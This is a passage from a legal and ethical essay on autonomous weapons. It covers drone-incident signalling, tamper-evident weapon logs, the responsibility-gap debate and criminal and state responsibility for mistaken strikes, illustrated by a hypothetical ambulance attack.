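Research on drones gives this argument some support. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams, 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams told that the aircraft was a drone proposed military strikes in return. All three teams told that it had a crew of four, all killed, proposed strikes. If three teams would have proposed strikes in either scenario and the other four in neither, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of producing this result.

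Russia's responses to two real shootdowns differed in a similar way. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg adds that a government can disavow the loss of a drone more easily because there is no dead or captured pilot.

Seven teams are a small sample, and the players were officers, not elected leaders. The games also tested how a state reacts to losing a drone, not to being attacked by one. The results suggest that Poland could shoot down intruders at fairly low risk, but also that a state can send drones across a border, lose them and try again without serious consequences. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites other researchers who expect automated systems to make crises worse, partly because errors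 can go unnoticed when machines replace people, though that work is largely conceptual.

Ambiguity about intent helps keep the peace after a single incident, but probably not if one side exploits it routinely. The victim then either tolerates a growing number of attacks or eventually retaliates, perhaps after a real accident. Poland's representative seemed to be worried about such tolerance when he warned the Security Council against letting airspace violations become "the accepted norm".

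### Making an explanation credible

Economists and political scientists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Anyone can apologise, so an apology reveals little. A signal is informative if only an honest state would send it.

Suppose avoiding retaliation is worth 3 points to any state. After an incident, a state can try to avoid retaliation by grounding the drones involved for six months. An honest state would lose 2 points from the grounding, leaving it 1 point ahead. A state planning further attacks would lose 5, leaving it 2 points behind, so it would only claim that the incident was an accident. Grounding the drones therefore shows that the incident probably was an accident. This method fails in wartime, because an honest state needs its drones too. Russia would have been very unlikely to ground the type of drone that entered Poland, whether or not the incursion was deliberate.

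Victims can also send signals. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that cannot be sure who attacked but can signal its ability to retaliate. In some outcomes of the model, the signal deters the attacker. But if a state's weapon really did malfunction, threatening that state can't undo the accident and may start the conflict that both sides wanted to avoid.

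### Tamper-evident logs

Disclosing a weapon's records could be a cheaper way for an honest state to prove an accident. The records would have to be hard to falsify. One method works as follows:

1. Before launch, the operators record the software version, target list, thresholds and search area, along with who approved them.
2. A computer calculates a short code, or hash, from this record. Changing even one character of the record produces a different hash.
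3. Each later entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks every link that follows.
4. The state deposits the latest hash with an outside body at fixed times. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but the state can no longer replace the record without detection.

The first entry matters most, because it exists even if the drone explodes or loses its radio link. In the town with the lowered threshold, it would show who made the change and when, but not why. A state could also enter false information from the start, leave a secret launch out of the log, or install a fault on purpose.

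Independent access to a system's logs is as important as the technology. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for human control over cyber weapons, with illustrative weights. A system earns full marks for auditing only if it logs each action, keeps the logs, and lets a body outside the deploying unit review them. In the eleven state-attributed cyber operations the paper examines, the technical evidence of responsibility was comparatively strong, but there were almost no legal consequences or compensation.

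### Reporting incidents, and why states refuse

Regular reports of malfunctions would also help, by giving other countries an accident rate to compare new incidents with. The reports would need checking, because an attacker benefits if others think its weapons are unreliable. If a state has 0.1 real accidents a year but convinces its rival that it has 1, the rival's estimate of the probability that an incident was intentional falls from 91 to 50 percent. Reports are more credible if they come before anyone complains, cover incidents on the state's own territory, and describe a repair that inspectors can verify.

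The benefit of sharing logs depends on how often honest states do it. In the earlier case of one deliberate strike and one accident a year, suppose the attacker never opens its logs. If honest states open theirs after half of all accidents, the probability that an unexplained strike was deliberate is 1/1.5, or 67 percent, which is still too low for the victim to act. If they open them after nine in ten accidents, the probability is 91 percent again. Honest states have to disclose their logs after more than two-thirds of accidents before a refusal is suspicious enough to act on. An agreed norm of disclosure could therefore achieve more than a few states volunteering their logs.

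States have understandable reasons to resist a requirement to disclose their logs. Logs can reveal what a sensor detects, which shapes the software will attack, and how to fool it, and an enemy could use this information to cause the incidents Gallego fears. Logs may support claims for compensation or criminal charges. Disclosure would also prevent a state from one day blaming the system for an attack the state intended. Showing the logs only to a few neutral inspectors would reduce the risk of helping an enemy, but not the other risks.

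More information might not deter attacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who sees only unreliable evidence of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty. One lesson of the model, according to slides from NSI (2019), is that better technology for identifying attackers will not always improve deterrence. Logs could reveal many more incidents without explaining them, which would make it easier for an attacker to pass off an attack as an accident.

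Most of the Polish investigation's file is secret or top secret, which shows how strong the habit of secrecy is, even among allies. On the same night, a Dutch F-35 fired a missile at a drone, and the missile destroyed a house in the Polish village of Wyryki. Prosecutors decided that the pilot had acted within his authority and closed that case too. Rzeczpospolita reports that the public will not learn whether the human or the equipment failed.

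## Why individuals are hard to hold responsible

Investigators could recover every log from an attack, learn exactly who did what, and still find nobody a court could convict. A hypothetical case shows how this could happen.

A commander wants to stop enemy trucks from using a country road. She releases munitions that circle above it, search for military vehicles and dive on any they find. According to the test report, which she has read, the munitions mistake 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. She expects about ten civilian vehicles on the road that afternoon. An operator watches a screen and has ten seconds to veto each attack. The screen labels one vehicle a military truck, and he lets the attack proceed. The vehicle is an ambulance, and the explosion kills the driver, a nurse and a patient.

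Three more people contributed from a distance. A developer trained the software and reported its error rate honestly. A procurement official approved the purchase. A defence minister waived a further review because the army needed the weapon urgently.

If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the munitions misclassify at least one of ten civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The commander took a serious risk of hitting civilians, although she did not want to hit any.

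### The argument that nobody can fairly take the blame

The idea of a machine that leaves nobody to blame began outside the debate about weapons. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A product's manual normally transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying how the product will behave. If a candle burns down a house, the user is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Machines that learn disrupt this transfer because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility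 for what it does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. His example is an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
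2. The programmer can't, because an autonomous machine makes choices that its programmer could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't, because her orders did not determine what the machine chose.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such machines in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow argues that respect for the people killed in war requires someone to answer for their deaths. He writes that an army that takes no responsibility for killing its enemies treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Yet nobody is to blame for some deaths in war, such as when a reliable missile malfunctions or a soldier honestly mistakes a bus for a tank. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons are a problem only if they leave more deaths unanswered than human soldiers do, and he expects them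 to misidentify fewer targets. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors for this comparison, and that human and machine errors often cause one another. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. His premise therefore depends partly on how often autonomous weapons do this, which nobody has measured.

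A person who can't predict what a weapon will do may still be at fault for supplying it. Sparrow defends the programmer by comparing a learning machine to a grown child, whose parents no longer answer for what it does. But programmers, unlike parents, decide how much their creation may learn and whether to sell it. Matthias accepts that the lift's maker might similarly be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

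Sparrow thinks commanders can be held responsible for what weapons like today's do. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. But Sparrow thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to take the blame. One reply is that the commander still decides whether to release the weapon. If she knows she can't predict what it will do, she has a stronger reason not to use it near civilians, and bears more responsibility if she does.

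Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would instead divide responsibility among people in the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This would give victims' relatives someone to hold to account, but a criminal court could not convict that person merely for volunteering.

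The premise that the machine cannot be punished is the hardest to deny. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that moves us morally, and that cutting a robot's access to the internet would not count. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Someone who thinks punishment serves only to prevent further harm could reply that an army can reprogram or scrap the machine, though that is closer to repair than to punishment. A better response is to accept the premise and deny that it matters. Bo's *Are programmers in or out of control* treats the crimes at issue as ones that people commit with autonomous weapons, because machines cannot have the mental element that the crimes require. If the machine is only a tool, like a rifle, it need not trouble us that nobody can punish it.

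By Sparrow's own reasoning, someone can answer for the ambulance. He writes that when a manufacturer discloses a weapon's limitations, the people who send it into battle take over the responsibility. The developer disclosed the 5 percent error rate, so the commander must answer for accepting it. Releasing the munitions may still have been the better choice if artillery fire on the same road would have endangered more civilians.

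### What the International Criminal Court must prove

A criminal conviction requires more than moral responsibility. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under a treaty, the ICC Statute. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. According to Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know a circumstance, such as a vehicle being an ambulance, only if they are actually aware of it.

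In 2009, ICC judges held in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba that this awareness must be close to certainty. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court kept this strict reading in its later judgment on Germain Katanga, another militia leader, and declined to base guilt on foreseeing or accepting a risk alone. Knowing that a strike has a 40 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle falls far short of that standard.

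In heavier traffic, the chance of at least one misclassification would be higher: 87 percent with 40 civilian vehicles on the road and 99 percent with 90. The commander would then be almost certain that the munitions would attack at least one civilian vehicle, although the risk to any particular one would still be 5 percent. When Bo wrote in 2025, courts had not had to decide whether that counts as knowledge, because nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

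Near-certainty might still not be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Prosecutors must also show that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack, and this commander was targeting trucks. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo 2022) notes that the ICC has used this crime to prosecute indiscriminate attacks. Coco reads the judgments as requiring at least that the accused knew civilians were in the area. The ambulance commander did know that, but munitions that spare 95 percent of civilian vehicles are much more selective than blind shelling.

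Other crimes in the Statute would not help prosecutors much. One covers attacks that cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but Coco points out that the accused must actually have judged the harm to be excessive. Another covers attacks on medical vehicles that display a protective emblem, and it also requires intent.

Software that keeps learning in the field would make proof harder still, because even its programmers can't predict precisely what it will do. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, worries that this could hinder prosecuting even people who deliberately use such a system to commit a crime.

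### The dispute over recklessness

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, sets a lower standard than the ICC Statute. It requires states to punish anyone who wilfully attacks civilians and causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this interpretation.

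Under that standard the commander could well be guilty, because she knew the error rate, expected civilian traffic and went ahead. Her best defence would be that the risk was justified because every alternative was worse. The United States and Israel both use AI in targeting, but the treaty does not bind them because they have not joined it.

Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, examines the mental state required for the crime of attacking civilians. She considers recklessness excluded from the ICC Statute, but lawyers still disagree about whether the Statute covers *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law that applies to people who foresee a possible harm and accept it. Bo favours including it, because the law would then better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians.

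But Bo also found that her proposal would help only in specific circumstances. In most situations where people and machines share targeting, prosecutors could not meet even the lower standard, because the machine changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge risks. The operator in the ambulance case read the words "military truck" and saw no danger, so he did not foresee a risk and accept it.

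Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the responsibility gap as the absence of any person with the required mental element. Coco credits Jain with the more specific claim that the real gap in the ICC system concerns people who foresaw a possible error and had reason to be more careful. The commander fits that description much better than the operator.

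The American law professor Jens David Ohlin has proposed a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Coco suggests that legislators also consider punishing negligence, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Negligence covers people who should have noticed an unjustifiable risk but did not, so it could apply to an operator who trusted the system's output too readily. Some early studies found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, though Coco acknowledges that other researchers dispute this.

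### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility might avoid the problem of intent. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, cites the customary rule that superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' war crimes can be guilty even if they only had reason to know of them. Under the ICC Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known, which is much easier to prove than near-certainty.

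Command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A munition isn't a person, and the operator lacked the mental element because he thought he was attacking a truck. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, would remove this obstacle. As Coco summarises their position, a crime in this context is a forbidden act, even if no moral agent performed it, so a commander could answer for a weapon roughly as she answers for a soldier. Coco sees the appeal but finds no support for it yet in practice or case law.

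West considers worries about an accountability gap overblown. She asks whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, used it lawfully and for its intended purpose, and fulfilled their duties if it misbehaved. If any answer is no and a war crime follows, West holds the commander liable. She also lists what a commander must know before relying on AI to select targets, including how many doubtful objects are in the area, how well the system tells them apart, how often its data are updated, and whether it tends to hold fire in ambiguous cases. She adds that the commander may not rely on the system if available staff could identify targets better.

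These are good tests of whether an attack was lawful, but they don't settle whether it was criminal. West starts from the premise that a war crime was committed, and there is no war crime without the mental element. The ambulance commander may have broken the duty to take precautions, but Bo points out that neither Additional Protocol I nor the ICC Statute makes that breach a crime in itself.

### Five people and one ambulance

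The table is based on the original facts. A national court might also apply its own laws on manslaughter or neglect of duty, which vary by country.

| Person | Guilty under the ICC Statute? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | No. He believed the target was a truck. | No, unless he noticed a danger and ignored it. |
| Commander | Probably not. She foresaw a risk, not a near-certainty. | Possibly, if the risk was unjustified. |
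| Developer | No. He disclosed the error rate and did not choose where to use the weapon. | Very unlikely. |
| Procurement official | No. | Unlikely, unless she knew that the army would use the weapon recklessly. |
| Minister | No. No subordinate committed a crime. | Unlikely, unless he knew what the review would have found. |

The operator has a strong defence because an honest mistake about the facts excludes knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. He also only failed to stop an attack, while the treaties define unlawful attacks as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Many national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act when the person had a duty to intervene, and Additional Protocol I requires states to repress serious violations that result from such failures. Bo finds the ICC Statute less clear, since its drafters deleted a provision on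 omissions. Even where the law punishes omissions, the person must have been able to act, and ten seconds with a misleading label may not have given the operator a real opportunity to do so.

The developer would be more blameworthy if he had found an error rate of 20 percent and reported 5 percent, because his lie would have kept the commander from making an informed decision. The lie might amount to fraud or negligent killing under national law. But the ICC would normally have to find that he acted for the purpose of facilitating a war crime to convict him of assisting it.

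The procurement official was better placed than the operator to prevent the deaths, because she could have demanded tests on roads with ambulances. Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The legal scholar Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, suggests that the individuals who carry out the review might be criminally responsible for a serious breach of this duty if it also binds them.

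The minister's waiver removed a safeguard, but it was a general decision about a weapon and had no connection to this road. The ICC Statute also sets a stricter test for civilian superiors than for military ones. To be held responsible, a minister must have known about subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

### If the commander had seen earlier errors

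Suppose the munitions had already attacked all three ambulances they encountered that week, and the commander had watched the recordings. Suppose she also knew that an ambulance used the road every afternoon. If the error rate for ambulances were really 5 percent, three errors in three encounters would happen only once in 8,000 times. She should therefore have realised that the test figure, an average over all civilian vehicles, did not hold for ambulances.

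The case for recklessness would now be very strong, and a conviction at the ICC would become realistic, because she could expect the munitions to attack an ambulance in the ordinary course of events. In Bo's view, both the ICC Statute and Additional Protocol I cover people who are practically certain that an attack will strike civilians but do not suspend it. Her lawyers would reply that she was aiming at trucks. They could cite the German scholar Kai Ambos, who holds that the attacker's purpose must be to harm civilians.

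The operator's position would change only if he had the commander's knowledge. If he recognised the ambulance and deliberately let the attack proceed, he could be guilty of a war crime. The commander might then also bear command responsibility, because her subordinate would have committed a crime that she had reason to expect. If she had instead sent the recordings to the minister and he had ordered her to carry on, he would have known what she knew and might be guilty too.

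A commander who had never watched the recordings would be harder to convict, so a rule based on actual knowledge gives officers a reason not to watch them. The Australian lawyer Tim McFarland has proposed interpreting knowledge under Article 30 to include wilful blindness, where someone strongly suspects a fact but avoids confirming it so they can deny knowing it. Coco reports that no ICC judgment has adopted this view and adds that even then, the intent to attack civilians could still be missing. Commanders already have a duty to investigate suspected crimes by their subordinates. A requirement to review every mistaken strike, whether or not anyone suspects a crime, would make it harder for them to remain ignorant.

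### The moral crumple zone

A court might find nobody guilty while the public and the army still blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

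One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a tank that the operators relied on for an estimate stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging problem that set off the accident, and chose not to shut down the reactor. Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for those mistakes.

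Elish sees the same danger with self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor it. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

The operator in the ambulance case is in a similar position. The log would show that he had ten seconds to veto the attack and did not, but it might not show who decided that ten seconds were enough or who chose the words on the screen. An inquiry that begins with the log could easily blame him without examining those decisions.

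But armies don't always blame the operator. The American inquiry into the Tornado shootdown cleared the Patriot crew, with good reason, but clearing them did not make the people responsible for the training and the classification criteria answer for the deaths. Operators are probably more likely to be blamed when the public demands a culprit and the alternative is to question an expensive weapon or a senior official.

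A new offence of negligence could encourage operators to check their screens more carefully, but prosecutors might use it mainly against operators because their mistakes are the easiest to prove. A fair version would apply equally to people who set the time limits, ignored test results or waived reviews. It would also excuse operators who had no real chance to notice an error.

### Three gaps with different causes

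People who speak of an accountability gap may have any of three situations in mind.

**Nobody is blameworthy.** Suppose the munitions had passed demanding tests and the commander had good reason to believe the road was closed to civilians, but an unforeseeable software failure led one munition to strike an ambulance. West calls such a failure an "error" and an unforeseeable hardware failure a malfunction. She accepts that neither makes anyone criminally liable, although the state may still owe compensation. Everyone could have foreseen the 5 percent error rate in the original case, so it was neither.

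Autonomy can create this responsibility gap because software that adapts may do things that even a careful person could not have predicted. Malfunctions in ordinary missiles can create it too. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily lead to a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The first claim is convincing for weapons with known error rates. The second is harder to accept if an army keeps using a weapon after an unexplained failure, but by then another such failure is foreseeable, and the people who keep using the weapon can deserve blame.

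Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can believe that someone else caused the mistake. In the ambulance case, the developer can point to his warning, the official to the tests, the minister to the emergency, the commander to the approved weapon and the operator to the screen. Each excuse is partly true, but together they don't show that nobody was at fault.

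**Someone is blameworthy, but no crime fits.** The original case falls into this category if the commander took an unjustified risk, at least under the ICC Statute. States caused this gap by defining war crimes mainly in terms of intended harm. They created no general crime of failing to take precautions, and Bo notes that there is no separate war crime for attacks that fail to distinguish between civilians and military targets. A gunner who carelessly shells a village can benefit from the same omissions.

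Autonomy widens this gap. A soldier who fires at a vehicle usually has some belief about what it is, whereas a commander who releases autonomous munitions may know only their error rate. Other people supervise attacks instead of carrying them out, so their faults become failures to intervene. Bo therefore expects prosecutions to depend more on omissions and on which risks people could foresee. Legislators can close much of this gap without deciding whether machines make real choices.

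**The conduct fits a crime, but nobody prosecutes.** This could easily happen in the changed case, in which the commander had watched the munitions attack three ambulances. Her own government might classify the recordings, accept her account or decide that a trial would harm morale. Bo observes that criminal cases about unlawful attacks are rare even for conventional weapons, partly because political will is lacking. The same lack of will could hinder prosecution of any crimes committed in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

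Autonomy can provide another excuse for this reluctance to prosecute, though it does not create it. A prosecutor must understand the software as well as the battle, and a government can blame the deaths on a technical fault. But a complete record of what the commander saw, and when, would make her knowledge easier to prove than that of a gunner who left no record. A new crime of recklessness would make no difference if the only government able to charge her refused to investigate.

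## Why states can avoid responsibility that the law gives them

The victims' country might have a claim against the state that launched the munitions even if no court could convict anyone over the ambulance, because state responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty person. Some lawyers therefore deny that autonomous weapons create any accountability gap. They are largely right about the law, but a state can escape the consequences in several ways, most of them older than AI.

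### The argument that no gap exists

The standard statement of the law of state responsibility is a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under the articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

An army's conduct is easy to attribute to its state. The conduct of any state organ, whatever its rank, is the conduct of the state. This covers privates, procurement officials and ministers, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I similarly makes each side responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and requires a side that violates the treaty to pay compensation "if the case demands". The type of weapon makes no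 difference, and Nayak and colleagues point out that attribution does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the act.

International law also treats the state as a single legal person, so a claimant can combine what different officials did and knew. In the ambulance case, that includes the commander's knowledge of the error rate, the minister's waiver and the operator's hurried check. A criminal court would examine each person's part separately, and each had some excuse. Taken together in a claim against the state, the parts look much more careless.

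A state can generally breach an obligation without fault or intent to harm, unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, as the ban on genocide does.

A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, make full reparation and, if circumstances require, promise not to repeat the conduct. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. Nobody can bring back the driver, the nurse and the patient, so their state could claim compensation for the families' losses and ask for an apology.

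The legal scholar Diego Mauri (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, agrees that there is no responsibility gap when a state uses an autonomous weapon to attack civilians deliberately or hits them through carelessness. He finds a gap only when the state was careful and the weapon still chose the wrong target, so the size of the gap depends on what counts as careful.

### When a mistake is not a breach

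Under the general law, a state can be responsible without being at fault, but it breaks many of an attacker's duties only if it is at fault. The duty of precaution, for example, requires "constant care" and "feasible" measures, not success. Many states define "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A state that did everything feasible and still hit an ambulance has not broken this duty.

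Even under the ban on attacking civilians, which looks stricter, Mauri reads international practice as excusing a mistake that was both honest and reasonable. A mistake is honest if the attackers really believed that the target was military, and reasonable if careful attackers with the same information could have believed it too. A court would consider the quality of the intelligence, the accuracy of the available weapons, and the urgency of the attack.

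In 2005 a claims commission did not hold Ethiopia responsible for the damage from its bombing of six civilian sites in Eritrea, describing "regrettable errors of targeting and of delivery" as tragic consequences of war. The United States took a similar position after its 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten people, seven of them children. The Pentagon called the strike an "honest mistake" and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. But a crew with confirmation bias interprets new evidence to fit what it already believes, so this explanation supports calling the mistake honest but makes it harder to call reasonable.

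Courts can reject a defence of mistake. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which had 298 people on board when a missile hit it over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The judges thought those who fired had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but still found that Russia had violated the right to life.

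The defence should fail if officials ignored warnings, or if they used a weapon without finding out how often it errs in the conditions where they used it. Mauri notes that the existing standards are about what people believed, and a classification by software is not a belief. Investigators would need an intelligible explanation from the system to tell a fault that the state should have found from an error that nobody could have prevented. The defence should therefore also fail if nobody can explain the error because the state chose a system that keeps no usable record.

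### How weaker human control lowers the standard of care

Suppose most armies give an operator a minute and two sources of information before any strike on a vehicle. A state whose operator had ten seconds and one label on a screen would struggle to argue that his mistake was reasonable.

Twenty years later, a ten-second check of a single label is standard. The operator makes the same mistake and the same people die, but the state's lawyers can now show that he did what any trained operator would have done. They can also argue that a longer check was not feasible, because the army no longer employs the analysts who used to do it.

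As armies come to expect less of a careful attacker, fewer mistakes breach the duty of care, even though its wording stays the same. This erosion of the norm weakens accountability. A government can therefore reduce its future liability by helping to make weak human control normal, whether or not it intends to.

However, a court can find a common practice unreasonable. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt available precautions. An international court could likewise decide that ten seconds is too short, even if many armies allow no more.

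That safeguard works only if a case reaches a court. Judges also know little about what is practicable in battle and would probably look to military practice for guidance. A treaty requirement that a person always be able to recall the weapon would be less vulnerable to drift in that practice, because a court would only have to establish whether someone could recall it.

### Malfunctions and force majeure

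A government whose weapon went wrong can deny any breach by arguing that it took reasonable care and could not have detected the fault. Alternatively, it can plead force majeure, which excuses conduct that would otherwise be a breach.

A state can plead force majeure if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. Difficulty in complying is not enough. The plea also fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. The state making the plea has to prove it, which matters because often only that state knows the facts.

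The plea would fail in the ambulance case because the army released the munitions even though such errors had been predicted in the test report. Arguing that the software had learned something unexpected in the field would not help the state much more. A state that deploys learning software can foresee that the software will sometimes behave in new ways, even if nobody may have predicted the particular error.

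A state could plausibly plead that events were beyond its control if a freak storm carried a well-tested drone across a border, since states have accepted bad weather as an excuse when their aircraft strayed into foreign airspace. Enemy interference is a less clear case. The plea might succeed if no one knew about the hacking method, but it should fail if the army had left a known weakness unrepaired.

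A 1906 dispute illustrates the limit. The cruiser USS *Chattanooga* was entering a Chinese harbour when a stray bullet from rifle practice on a French warship fatally wounded an American officer. The United States accepted that this was an accident, but it obtained reparation after arguing that the French officers in charge should have stopped the firing as the ship passed.

Even a successful plea of force majeure leaves open whether the state must compensate for material losses. The plea also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart. The Commission thought that the basic rules of humanitarian law are probably peremptory. If they are, a state may be unable to use the plea for an attack that violates them. A false claim of malfunction should be a weak legal defence, even if it is useful in a crisis.

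### Proxies and secret evidence

A state can also avoid responsibility by letting someone else carry out an attack. If a militia uses drones that a foreign government supplied, the militia's conduct is attributable to that government only if the militia acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. It held the United States responsible for its own support of the Contra rebels but not for everything the rebels did. Financing and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and helping plan their operations were not enough, as Nayak and colleagues recount. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control". The Commission answered that the tribunal had been dealing with a different problem, the criminal guilt of individuals.

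This test is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A government that writes a drone's target list and sets its thresholds may determine more about each attack than an officer who gives orders to a human fighter, while the militia might choose only the place and time of launch. A court could reasonably treat such settings as direction or control, but no court has had to decide the question. The denial should certainly fail if the government's own personnel launched the drones or chose their targets remotely, because the state would have acted through its own organs. It should also fail if the government later adopted the attack as its own.

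Secrecy can defeat a claim even when attribution would be simple, because the claimant normally has to prove its case while the attacker holds the logs, test results and video. Judges have sometimes compensated for this imbalance. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice inferred from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about them, and held it responsible for failing to warn ships.

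The court was flexible again in 2022, when it decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for invading it. The law professor Haim Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023) that the judges placed most of the burden of proof on Uganda for harm in territory it had occupied. They also held that the burden may shift to whichever side is better placed to establish a fact, and awarded general sums where nobody could count every injury. Abraham thinks the resulting rules are too vague. But they would be useful for autonomous weapons, because the state that holds the logs is nearly always better placed to explain an attack. If that state refuses to produce the logs, judges should draw conclusions against it, though no firm rule requires this.

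### Courts that need a state's consent

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, whether for that particular case, in a treaty, or by accepting its jurisdiction in general. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) counted 72 of the UN's 193 members as having accepted its jurisdiction in general. China, France, Russia and the United States had not.

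The court can rule on a state's conduct only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction, which decided the outcome when the Congolese government sued Uganda and Rwanda over the war in the Congo. Uganda had consented, and the judges ordered it to pay $325 million. Rwanda had not, so in 2006 the court dismissed that case without deciding whether Rwanda had done anything wrong.

Victims cannot bring a case there themselves. *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (Reisman, 2013) calls compensation in the law of war "depersonalized", because the law treats an injury to a person as an injury to that person's state. The victim's government may decide not to pursue a claim, perhaps because it depends on the attacker for weapons. If a government attacks people in its own country, there may be no other state willing to complain on their behalf.

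National courts offer little more. A state is generally immune from lawsuits in another country's courts over what its armed forces do, and its own courts are often reluctant to judge military operations. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that this near-total immunity rests on policy choices, not legal necessity, and that the reasons for those choices are inadequate.

A state may lawfully refuse to consent to a court's jurisdiction, so no court can reject the refusal as a bad defence. The refusal is still a bad political argument, because governments that oppose a new treaty on the grounds that existing law is sufficient should be willing to let a court apply that law to them.

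### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew engage them. During the fight, an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used.

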